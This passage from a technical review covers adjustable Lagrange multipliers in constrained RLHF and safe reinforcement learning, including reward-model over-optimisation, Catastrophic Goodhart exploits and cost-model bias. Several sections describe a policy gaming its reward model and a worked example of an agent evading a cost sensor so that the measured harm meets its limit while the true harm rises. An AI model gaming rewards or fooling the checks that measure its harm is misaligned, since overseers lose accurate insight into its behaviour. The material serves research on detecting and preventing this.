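where Var(C) is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1 and β is 0.1, raising λ by 0.1 lowers the average cost by about 1. There is no sudden switch between a cautious and a reckless policy, as there was in the example with tied policies. A smaller β makes the response steeper, however, and a steep response makes overshoot more likely.

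Each update takes a lot of computation, because large networks have to generate and score every response. Robot experiments can make thousands of updates to λ, whereas one of the language-model methods described below makes 20. With so few updates, a controller that reaches the right λ slowly on a robot may never reach it on a language model.

The cost itself is also less reliable. Safety Gym's software counts unsafe steps exactly. The cost models in Safe RLHF ranked only about three-quarters of test pairs the way the labellers did. Larger batches average out random errors but not systematic ones, which change the level of real harm at which the controller settles. (A policy may also learn to exploit such errors.)

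*Safety as a Budget* (2026) applies two multipliers to models that read both images and text, one to limit the rate of harmful assistance and one to limit the rate of unjustified refusals. One of the automatic scorers tested overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points. If the limit is a few percent, this bias keeps the measured rate above it even when the model never refuses wrongly, so the multiplier keeps rising. The refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, although a separate judge put unjustified refusals at 2%. The rate of harm on new prompts was 7.6%, barely better than the 8.9% without any limits, probably because the needless pressure against refusing counteracted the limit on harm.

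Language-model developers have the advantage that harmful responses during training usually reach no users, so the main difficulty with an oscillating harm score is picking and testing the right saved version of the model.

### What an average over prompts can hide

Unlike a Safety Gym robot, which repeats the same task in different layouts, a language model answers both recipe questions and requests for weapons. A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers about recipes offset dangerous answers about weapons. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their smallest example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, even though the second response is unsafe.

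The same thing can happen with a small group of severe failures. Suppose the limit is −3, as in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, and a model's responses are either ordinary or severely harmful, with each severely harmful response having a harm score of 15. The table gives the share of severely harmful responses that the limit permits.

| Cost of an ordinary response | Chance that a labeller calls it unsafe | Severely harmful responses permitted |
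|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| −6 | 0.2% | 14.3% |
| −10 | 0.005% | 28.0% |

Lowering the scores of ordinary responses from −4 to −6 makes almost no practical difference to users, since nearly all of those responses were already safe. Yet it lets the number of severely harmful responses almost triple without changing the average cost. Because the average cost is exactly at its limit in all three rows, the controller leaves λ unchanged.

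Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces C with its positive part, C₊, so that safe responses count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. In the first row of the table, the average of C₊ would be about 0.8, and λ would rise.

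RePO in effect requires C₊ to average zero, which a neural network is unlikely to achieve exactly. Under plain dual ascent, λ could then rise but never fall, as in ALaM, which gives each state its own multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also penalises only the excess but drops the adjustable multiplier, on the grounds that it makes training unstable and ensures safety only on average. Developers must then choose the penalty weight in advance again.

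Under a limit on the share of unsafe responses, as in *Safety as a Budget*, a very safe answer also counts no more than a barely safe one. But a model can meet this limit while failing on an entire topic. If 1% of prompts concern self-harm and the model answers all of them dangerously and the rest safely, the overall rate is 1%, which meets a limit of 2%. Developers could give each topic its own limit and multiplier, but a batch of 128 prompts would contain only one or two about self-harm, far too few to adjust that multiplier reliably.

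### Limits that hold with high probability

Safe RLHF also gives no guarantee that the finished model meets even the average limit, since the measured average comes from a finite sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Their method, HC-RLHF, has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
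2. Train the model under a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost over the test set. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The bound in the last step is

average + t · s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test responses, and t depends on the permitted risk of error, δ. With s = 8, δ = 5% and 1,000 test responses, the measured average has to be about 0.4 below the limit. With 100 responses, it has to be 1.3 below. The second step is stricter because training reuses the same prompts many times, which makes the model look safer on them than it is.

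HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit with probability at most δ. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes such guarantees as conditional because they certify the solution that the algorithm returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. The HC-RLHF paper reports that, in tests on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

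The guarantee still covers only the average score from the cost model, so the model in the first row of the table above would easily pass the test at a limit of 0, even though one in 19 of its responses is severely harmful. The guarantee also weakens if developers test many saved versions and keep one that passes. If 20 versions were all slightly over the limit and each had a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%.

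### Predicting the next step

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) address the oscillations themselves in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Like Müller and colleagues, they want the last model to converge, not just the average over the run, because developers normally deploy the last one.

When reward and cost are both linear, the two variables circle the solution, as in the earlier example with a reward of 2x. With finite steps, they spiral outward. Each update multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), where a is the step size times the strength of the link between the two variables. If a is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per update and doubles in about 140 updates.

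Their remedy, an optimistic update, assumes that the latest change will continue. Write gₜ for the current excess cost. The controller then uses

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ = gₜ + (gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

If the excess was 3 in the last batch and is 5 now, the controller treats it as 7. Applying this correction to both variables reverses the spiral in the linear problem, so the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per update.

This method is a proportional-integral controller with K_P equal to K_I, because the added change in cost acts as a proportional term, as in PPO-EAL. Equal gains add almost no damping at very small step sizes, as in the PID tests by Spoor and colleagues, but can add a good deal at large ones.

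Li and colleagues prove that the last model and the last λ approach the solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within every limit, that scores are bounded, that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, and that each update is exact. For models with parameters, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, assuming the errors in each update are small. Because these errors accumulate, the bound multiplies the error term by up to 200 if the distance to the solution shrinks by 1% per update.

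They illustrate the method with a model that chooses between two responses. The first has a reward of 1 and the second 0, and the limit allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already chooses it 30% of the time and is the best permitted policy, with λ* = 1. With step sizes of 0.6, ordinary updates diverged and optimistic ones converged. A smaller step would also have helped. Near the solution, ordinary simultaneous updates increase the distance from it by about 2% per update at a step size of 0.6, but at 0.2 the KL penalty is enough to reduce that distance, though only by 0.1% per update.

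The test on a real language model has the same limitation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They set the step size for λ to 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the original, to make ordinary updates unstable. The optimistic version met the limit and earned competitive rewards, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. The optimistic update evidently handles large step sizes better, but it is still unclear whether it improves on a well-tuned ordinary run.

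### Adjusting λ without online reinforcement learning

Constrained preference optimisation maximises a preference-based reward, minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit on average cost. Safe RLHF does this by generating and scoring new responses throughout training. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, avoid this by using PD-DPO, which builds on Direct Preference Optimization.

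PD-DPO first trains a model on the helpfulness comparisons alone. For a given λ, it then trains a second model on the harmlessness comparisons, taking the information about reward from the first model's probabilities. Wei and colleagues prove that this has the same solutions as training reward and cost models and then maximising R − λC minus the KL penalty, but PD-DPO needs neither a reward model nor a cost model.

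Updating λ requires the second model's average cost, which the method estimates from 1,024 stored examples with safety labels. The estimate gives more weight to responses that the current model is more likely to write than the reference model was. The adjustment took 20 training steps and less than an hour, starting from a model trained with λ fixed at 2. λ rose while the estimated cost was over its limit and then fell.

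Reweighting old responses works only while the new model stays close to the reference model. If the new model gives every token in a 200-token response a 2% higher probability, that response gets 52 times its original weight, so a few responses can dominate the estimate.

Wei and colleagues varied the limit and scored the resulting models with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF:

| λ | Average cost | Average reward |
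|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | −10.6 | 0.1 |
| Adjusted, limit 1.16 | −12.2 | 1.4 |
| Adjusted, limit 1.20 | −10.1 | 2.4 |
| Adjusted, limit 1.24 | −7.4 | 4.1 |
| Adjusted, limit 1.28 | −3.0 | 6.4 |
| Adjusted, limit 1.40 | −0.8 | 8.1 |

At a similar cost, adjusting λ gave a higher reward than keeping it fixed, but the adjusted runs also had extra training, and each result comes from a single run. Loosening the limit makes the model more helpful and less harmless, so the limit works as a control. However, its value is no longer easy to interpret. A limit of 1.20 produced an average cost of −10.1 on the judge's scale, and changing the limit by 0.12 moved that cost by 9 points.

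PD-DPO also caps λ. Wei and colleagues tried caps of 5, 10, 20 and 30 and got identical scores, because λ never reached 5. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when the cap is low enough to restrict λ. A cap below λ* would leave the cost above its limit permanently. PD-DPO's theoretical guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the models from the training run at random for each prompt, so it does not ensure that the last model meets the limit.

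Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and apply λ when it answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt and return the one with the highest R − λC. Because the average cost never rises as λ increases, they can find the value that meets the cost limit by binary search on a small calibration set of prompts. λ then stays fixed, so it doesn't oscillate, but there is no feedback to correct it if users' prompts differ from the calibration set and the cost drifts from its limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity.

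### Limits on response length

Developers also use adjustable multipliers to shorten the long chains of reasoning that models write before answering. *LACONIC* (2026) sets a budget of B tokens for the average response and gives a response of length L the cost

(L − B)/B

With a budget B of 2,000 tokens, a response of 3,000 tokens has a cost of 0.5 and one of 1,000 tokens has a cost of −0.5. Dividing by B means the same gains can suit different budgets. *Leash* (2025) uses a similar update and keeps λ between a minimum and a maximum, which prevents the windup seen in Safe RLHF's rule. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimises length and uses the multiplier to keep accuracy above a threshold.

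A limit on the average suits length much better than harm. LACONIC is designed to let short answers to easy questions offset long answers to olympiad problems, because total compute depends only on the sum of the lengths. Software can also count length exactly, so length controllers avoid the errors of a learned cost model.

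## Controllers and over-optimised reward models

A reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements, so it overrates some responses. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to score highly, so the language model eventually produces those responses. The reward model's score then keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Developers usually try to prevent it with a KL penalty, and a controller can adjust that penalty to hold the trained model at a chosen distance from the reference model. This prevents over-optimisation only if developers have chosen the right distance, and they cannot determine that distance from the controller's own measurements.

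### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before its responses get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then fine-tuned a language model with PPO to raise a proxy's score, mostly without a KL penalty, and recorded the gold score during training.

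The gold score first rose and then fell, and it closely followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. (In this formula, d is not a cost limit and β is not the KL coefficient.) The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at

log d = α/β − 1

If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a fraction of its maximum is x(1 − log x). The curve's constants cancel, so one table covers every reward model that follows the curve.

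| KL divergence, relative to the best value | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| 4 times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |
| 10 times | −48% |

A developer who misses the best KL divergence by a factor of two loses less than a tenth of the gain, and stopping too early costs less than stopping too late. (The formula is unreliable very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.)

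The best KL divergence is hard to carry over from one reward model to another. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies peaked at a higher divergence. The divergence at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. If α/β is 3, it is about 55 nats, and lowering β by 10% raises it to about 106. The size of the language model mattered much less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

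They also warn that their models, which were far less capable than today's, were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curve may not hold for models that can.

### Stopping at a distance

Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient in one experiment. At any given KL divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalised runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as the others but converged earlier, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) cites their work as evidence that a KL term alone does not prevent reward hacking.

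If the result holds generally, a KL controller cannot produce a better model than a developer who stops an unpenalised run at the right moment, but it can make the timing less critical. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A run twice as long as it should be therefore ends at about four times the best divergence and loses 39% of the gain. A controller with the right target would hold the model near the peak for the rest of the run.

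The controller cannot find that target by itself. As the model passes the peak in gold score, the KL divergence and the proxy score keep rising, and only the gold score falls. Ordinary training has no gold model, so somebody has to collect fresh human judgements to detect the decline.

A target beyond the peak harms the model if the controller is two-sided, meaning that it also weakens the penalty when the divergence is below the target. Suppose the best divergence is 10 nats, and a run with its starting coefficient would settle at 12, which keeps more than 99% of the peak gain. With a target of 40, the controller lowers the coefficient until the model reaches 40 nats, where only 61% of the peak gain is left. With a target of 80, the model ends up worse than it was before training. A floor under the coefficient prevents the controller from weakening the penalty this far, but it doesn't help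 determine whether 12 nats was a good place to stop.

KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing optimisation methods. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Even with n = 60,000, its divergence is only about 10 nats, and reinforcement learning needs far more divergence to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score, while small, well-targeted changes can alter its behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score.

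Developers can also move the peak by collecting new judgements and training a new reward model partway through. If they split the distance d into k equal rounds, the formula predicts an additional gain of βd log k, and the best total distance becomes k times as large. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but they did not test it.

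### Limits on the reward scores

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) control the reward scores instead of the KL divergence. Each reward has what they call a proxy point, the score beyond which the reward becomes misleading. Their methods use Lagrange multipliers to bring each score to its proxy point and keep it there.

GPT-2 was trained to supply the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. Two rewards compared the model's line with the real one. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches, counting synonyms as matches, and the intent score measures whether both lines do the same thing, such as asking a question. The average of six other automatic measures, three of overlap with the real line and three of diversity, served as a proxy for human judgement.

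To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues first trained models on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and looked for the score at which the evaluation began to fall. But the two rewards are correlated, so this score for one reward depends on the level of the other. They therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation as a function of both scores and took its highest point. The main experiments used 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

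In their most successful method, ξ-PPO, training keeps the KL divergence as small as possible, subject to each reward score Rᵢ being equal to its proxy point θᵢ. In simplified form, the multipliers follow

ξᵢ ← ξᵢ + η(θᵢ − Rᵢ)

where η is the step size. This is integral control, but the multiplier may change sign. While a score is below its proxy point, ξᵢ rises, and a positive ξᵢ rewards the model for increasing that score. Once the score has passed the point, ξᵢ falls and can become negative, which penalises any further increase. A cost multiplier, by contrast, stops at zero and can push only one way.

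| Method | What training does | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximises a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, with an adaptive KL penalty | Below the best two |
| PPO-SAT | Minimises squared distances from the proxy points, with fixed weights | Below the best two |
| All-PPO | Maximises the weighted sum, with each score at or below its proxy point | Below the best two |
| μ-PPO | Minimises KL, with each score at or above its proxy point | Second best |
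| ξ-PPO | Minimises KL, with each score equal to its proxy point | Best by a small margin |

Each result is an average over five runs. The comparison was fair in computation because PPO and PPO-SAT each had ten runs to find good weights, the same number used to search for the proxy points. All-PPO oscillated most, probably because its objective rewards raising the same scores that its constraints limit. Under μ-PPO, the intent score drifted past its proxy point, which may explain why μ-PPO performed slightly worse than ξ-PPO.

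ξ-PPO did worse when the proxy points used as limits were both set 10% lower or both 10% higher. With the lower points, it improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. With the higher points, the KL divergence did not restrain the model, which over-optimised the rewards. Proxy points that allowed for the correlation between the rewards worked better than those found for each reward separately. In runs three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, although one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the normal length.

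This test is small, and its gold standard is weak. Moskovitz and colleagues say they chose the evaluation so that over-optimisation would occur, not to model human preferences. In one example, a patient describes a sore throat and a headache. ξ-PPO's reply includes a question about fever and scores 0.70, while a PPO-SAT reply with a request for the patient's name and the words "Moth Moth" still scores 0.60.

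### Searching for the limits during training

Finding the proxy points took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. With two rewards, the method keeps three candidate pairs of limits. They used ξ-PPO to train the model towards each pair and measured the evaluation score there. The method then replaces the worst pair with a new one, usually on the opposite side of the other two, and the process repeats.

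The result is one controller inside another. The inner loop adjusts the multipliers to hold the scores at their setpoints, and the outer loop moves the setpoints to improve the evaluation result. The outer loop can find the peak because it measures that result directly. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need at least some access to the true objective.

The search achieved a strong evaluation result in 256,000 training steps, whereas ten runs to find weights or proxy points, plus a final run, take about 1.4 million. With three rewards instead of two, it still beat PPO while using a third of the steps. But the range of reachable limits was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been good. The search started near the untrained model's own scores because random starting points often produced pairs that the model could not reach. It also sometimes stopped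 at a local peak, or passed through a good region on the way to its next candidate without detecting it.

### Saturated multipliers

Moskovitz and colleagues pass ξ through the tanh function, which turns any number into a weight between −1 and 1, to keep noisy updates from making the weight too large. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, reimplemented ξ-PPO for larger models and found that tanh made the multipliers change too slowly, so the weights stayed high for too long after the scores had reached their targets. Large batches left few training steps for the multipliers to adjust.

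Engineers call this saturation. A fully open gas valve cannot open further, however cold the house is, and an integral controller operating it is prone to windup. With tanh, the weight barely rises once it is near 1, while the errors continue to add up. The algorithm published by Moskovitz and colleagues also multiplies each step of ξ by 1 − tanh²(ξ), so at a weight of 0.96 the steps are 8% of their normal size.

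Suppose the error is large enough to move ξ by 0.1 per update when ξ is near zero, and that the score stays below its proxy point for 40 updates and then above it by the same amount. At the crossing, the tanh weight is 0.92. Ten updates later it is still 0.90, and it reaches zero only about 40 updates after the crossing. Until then, training rewards the model for raising a score that is already misleading.

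Dai and colleagues replaced tanh with a clip that keeps the multiplier itself between −1 and 1. In the example, the clipped multiplier reaches 1 after ten updates and stays there, so there is no windup. It returns to zero within ten updates after the crossing.

### A steady proxy score with a changing gold score

With faster multipliers, the controller held the proxy score near its limit, but this did not solve the problem, as the gold score kept changing. Response lengths also varied unpredictably, and training was less stable than with the other methods. Dai and colleagues used Alpaca-7B as the language model, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, and proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. To set the limit, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, noted the proxy score at which the gold score peaked, and chose the most cautious value.

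Many policies have the same average proxy score, and some are much better than others. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty let the model reach a given proxy score at a lower KL divergence, and the gold score depended only on the divergence. A proxy-score limit measured in unpenalised runs can therefore correspond to a different gold score when the algorithm minimises the divergence, as ξ-PPO does.

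Dai and colleagues' own method, BSPO, restricts the responses themselves. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token in its training data. If it gives a token a probability below 0.0001, BSPO treats the token as unfamiliar and assigns it a very low value, so the language model learns to avoid it. The evidence for this idea is fairly direct. In one experiment, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when responses contained only familiar tokens, against 58% when they contained unfamiliar ones and the 50% expected from guessing.

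BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies. It also kept improving at KL divergences where models trained with a KL penalty were already getting worse. In a separate test, GPT-4o instead of a gold model compared the responses. The table gives Elo ratings, and the starting model's rating was 1178.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| Lowest score from four reward models | 1202 | 1195 |
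| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

This test did not include ξ-PPO, and the paper shows ξ-PPO's scores in the main comparison only as curves. The paper's ξ-PPO is also a competing team's version of the method, with a single reward model in place of METEOR and the intent score. The results do show that holding a proxy score steady is not enough to keep quality from changing.

The method in the middle row of the table uses an ensemble of reward models, which makes it harder for a language model to exploit the errors of any one of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) found that an ensemble combined with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without lowering performance. Dai and colleagues still saw over-optimisation with ensembles of four in their gold-model experiments, and they suggest that all four models can overrate the same unfamiliar responses.

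### Extreme errors at a small KL divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can sometimes exploit a reward model while staying very close to the reference model. The proxy score is U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the reward model's error. The result applies if the proxy scores of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0 as t grows.

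The exploiting policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time. With a small probability c/t, it gives a response that scores at least t, which adds about c or more to the average score, whatever t is. If the reference model gives such responses with probability q, the KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log((c/t)/q)

With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t grows. The table compares a heavy tail, q = 1/t³, with a light one, q = e^(−t), for a policy that adds at least 10 to the average score.

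| Score of the exploit, t | How often the policy uses it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the proxy score is heavy-tailed, no KL coefficient is large enough to rule out exploitation, because the policy can always reach the same average score with less divergence by favouring more extreme responses. If the true value V is light-tailed, its average stays close to the reference model's, so the enormous proxy score brings no real improvement. An adaptive controller would make things worse, because it would measure a divergence far below its target and weaken the penalty.

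Kwa and colleagues think a controller with a finite KL target is likely to end with little or no improvement in true value. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme uses up some of the permitted divergence. When the average score is already high, lowering ordinary quality reduces the score less than exploiting less often does.

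ξ-PPO would be especially exposed to heavy-tailed errors. It looks for the smallest KL divergence at which the average score equals its proxy point, and a rare, absurdly overrated response would be the cheapest way to get there. METEOR and the intent score cannot exceed 1, so this could not happen in the original experiments, but many learned reward models have no such maximum.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and they think it more likely that the score and the divergence will both grow. PPO can also reinforce only the responses it samples. A one-in-a-billion response will probably never appear in a run of two million samples, although training might approach it through similar, less extreme responses. Developers can rule out the effect by capping the score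 of each response.

Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. For random text, it was unclear whether the larger model's scores were heavy-tailed. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03.

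A reward model with light-tailed errors can still be over-optimised. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no maximum and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall instead. If the true value had a maximum, it would level off rather than fall, so independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that independence holds in practice. For example, a reward model may learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

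### Errors close to the reference model

Using a KL limit means assuming that a reward model is most reliable near the reference model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a numerical example in which this assumption fails. A model produces one of five outputs, a to e, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and its average true reward is 0.31.

One proxy overrates the two rarest outputs. As training optimises this proxy more strongly, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40, much like the curve Gao and colleagues found. The other proxy overrates output a, the most common one, and the true reward falls from the start, so the best KL target is zero.

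A KL limit cannot protect against both errors equally because they move the model different distances from the reference. A model that always chose e would be log(1/0.005) = 5.3 nats away, while one that always chose a would be only 0.7 nats away. A limit of 1 nat therefore rules out complete exploitation of the first proxy but allows it for the second.

Conversely, a policy far from the reference model can be good if the reward model is reliable there. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train the reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-n sampling would pick, while still predicting the human preferences in its training data. This lowers scores that the data do not support. They ran PPO without a KL penalty on a summarisation task. The resulting policy had a high KL divergence from the reference model, and it generally performed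 as well as or better than models from other leading methods. With best-of-n sampling, the new reward model raised the share of summaries that beat human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%.

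## When the measured cost is a proxy for harm

A policy can exploit errors in a cost model just as it can exploit errors in a reward model. The agent gains λ in reward for each unit it cuts from the measured cost, whether it does less harm or does harm that the measurement misses. Raising λ increases the incentive to do both.

### A sensor with a blind side

The robot in the earlier worked example earns a reward of −(x − 3)²/2 for driving with boldness x. Its true cost is x, and the cost limit is 1. Suppose a sensor counts the robot's contacts with obstacles, but the robot can learn to brush past obstacles on a side the sensor does not cover. The measured cost is then x − g, where g is the part of the cost that the sensor misses. Keeping contacts on the blind side takes awkward manoeuvres, which reduce the reward by g²/(2k). The sensor is easier to evade when k is larger, and impossible to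 evade when k = 0.

For a given λ, the robot maximises

−(x − 3)²/2 − g²/(2k) − λ(x − g − 1)

The best choices are x = 3 − λ and g = kλ, so raising λ by 1 lowers the true cost by 1 and increases the deception by k. The controller stops adjusting λ when the measured cost x − g equals 1, which gives

λ = 2/(1 + k), true cost = 3 − 2/(1 + k)

| k | λ | Deception g | True cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
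| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1 |

Without a limit, the true cost would be 3. At k = 9, the controller has barely changed how the robot drives, yet the measured cost is exactly on target.

A better controller does not change the true cost at which training settles. Dual ascent and a well-tuned PID controller both settle only when the measured cost equals the limit, though the PID controller gets there with less overshoot.

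In this example, feedback raises the true cost. A fixed weight of 2 would keep the true cost at 1 for every k, because x = 3 − λ does not depend on k. The measured cost would fall to 1 − 2k, and a controller would respond by lowering λ. The fixed weight has this advantage only if the designer already knows the right value, which controllers were supposed to find.

The robot might also learn to drive safely first, with λ = 2, and discover the blind side later. As g grows, the measured cost dips below the limit, λ falls, and the robot drives more boldly until the measured cost returns to the limit of 1. If g grows slowly, the measured cost barely changes while λ gradually falls. Developers would see the same pattern if the robot were getting better at driving safely.

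A low λ with the limit met can therefore mean either that safety is easy or that the robot is making the sensor read too low. Compare the robot at k = 9 with a second robot whose measured cost equals its true cost and whose reward is −(x − 3)²/20. For any fixed λ, both settle at a measured cost of 3 − 10λ and earn the same reward. At the limit, λ is 0.2 for both, but the true cost is 2.8 for the first robot and 1 for the second. Once training has settled, no analysis of reward, measured cost and λ can tell them apart.

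### Bias and noise

Unlike deception, a constant sensor bias does not grow with λ. If the limit is 1 and a sensor always reads 0.5 too low, the true cost settles at 1.5, and developers who discover the bias can correct for it by lowering the limit by 0.5. Zero-mean noise makes λ fluctuate, but the average true cost stays near the limit as long as the policy cannot predict the errors.

A cost model can also overestimate harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives examples in which the Safe RLHF cost model scored answers labeled "safe" at 0.70 and 0.80, on the unsafe side of its limit, because it reacted to certain terms regardless of context. The first effect of this bias is to make a language model too cautious, but it also lets the model lower its measured cost by rewording an answer without changing the content.

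Noise can turn into bias when training selects for low readings.

### Underestimated costs in off-policy learning

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from episodes produced by the current policy. Off-policy algorithms also reuse episodes from older policies, so they need fewer new ones, which helps when new episodes are dangerous. But they depend heavily on a critic that estimates the future cost of each action. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that these estimates tend to be too low.

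Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 10 and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest of the ten averages 6.9. When λ is positive, training favours actions with low estimated costs, so the policy tends to choose the underestimated ones. The critic also learns the cost of each state partly from its own estimate for the next state, which lets the errors accumulate. Training the critic on old episodes makes the errors larger because the new policy behaves differently from the policies that produced those episodes.

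Wu and colleagues point out that such errors matter more for cost than for reward. A policy can improve as long as the critic ranks the rewards of actions correctly, but the controller compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. With a limit of 10, a true cost of 10.5 and an estimate of 9.5, λ falls when it should rise.

To measure the error, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes at various points in training and compared the actual costs with the critic's estimates. Under an off-policy version of dual ascent, the critic severely underestimated costs and the agent did poorly at meeting its limit. Their remedy, CAL, trains several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. It then replaces the estimated cost with

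average estimate + w × standard deviation of the estimates

CAL's cost estimate is high where its critics' estimates differ, so the agent avoids actions whose cost is uncertain. CAL also adds a quadratic penalty, as APPO does, to damp oscillations. Steadier training keeps the agent in familiar states, where the critics' estimates converge and the safety margin shrinks as a result.

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Safety Gym tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits, with six seeds each. On every task, it outperformed three other off-policy methods when data were scarce, including one with PID control of λ. It matched leading on-policy methods with far fewer samples and violations. CAL differs from the PID method in more than its cost estimate, so the test with w = 0, which removes the margin, is more informative. In that test, violations rose significantly, and on two button-pressing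 tasks the agent never found a policy within the limit. A very large w limited the reward.

Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a real advertising platform, where it bid for 47,244 advertisers, each with a target return on investment. The policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in payments of 226 in scaled units with a violation rate of 17.3%, compared with 58 and 23.1% for the PID method.

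PID control cannot correct an underestimated cost when that estimate is its input. Developers could instead update λ from the actual costs of fresh episodes. λ would then keep rising until the actual cost met the limit, and the critic would be needed only to estimate which policy changes reduce cost. However, this would require more fresh episodes, and off-policy learning is meant to reduce the number needed.

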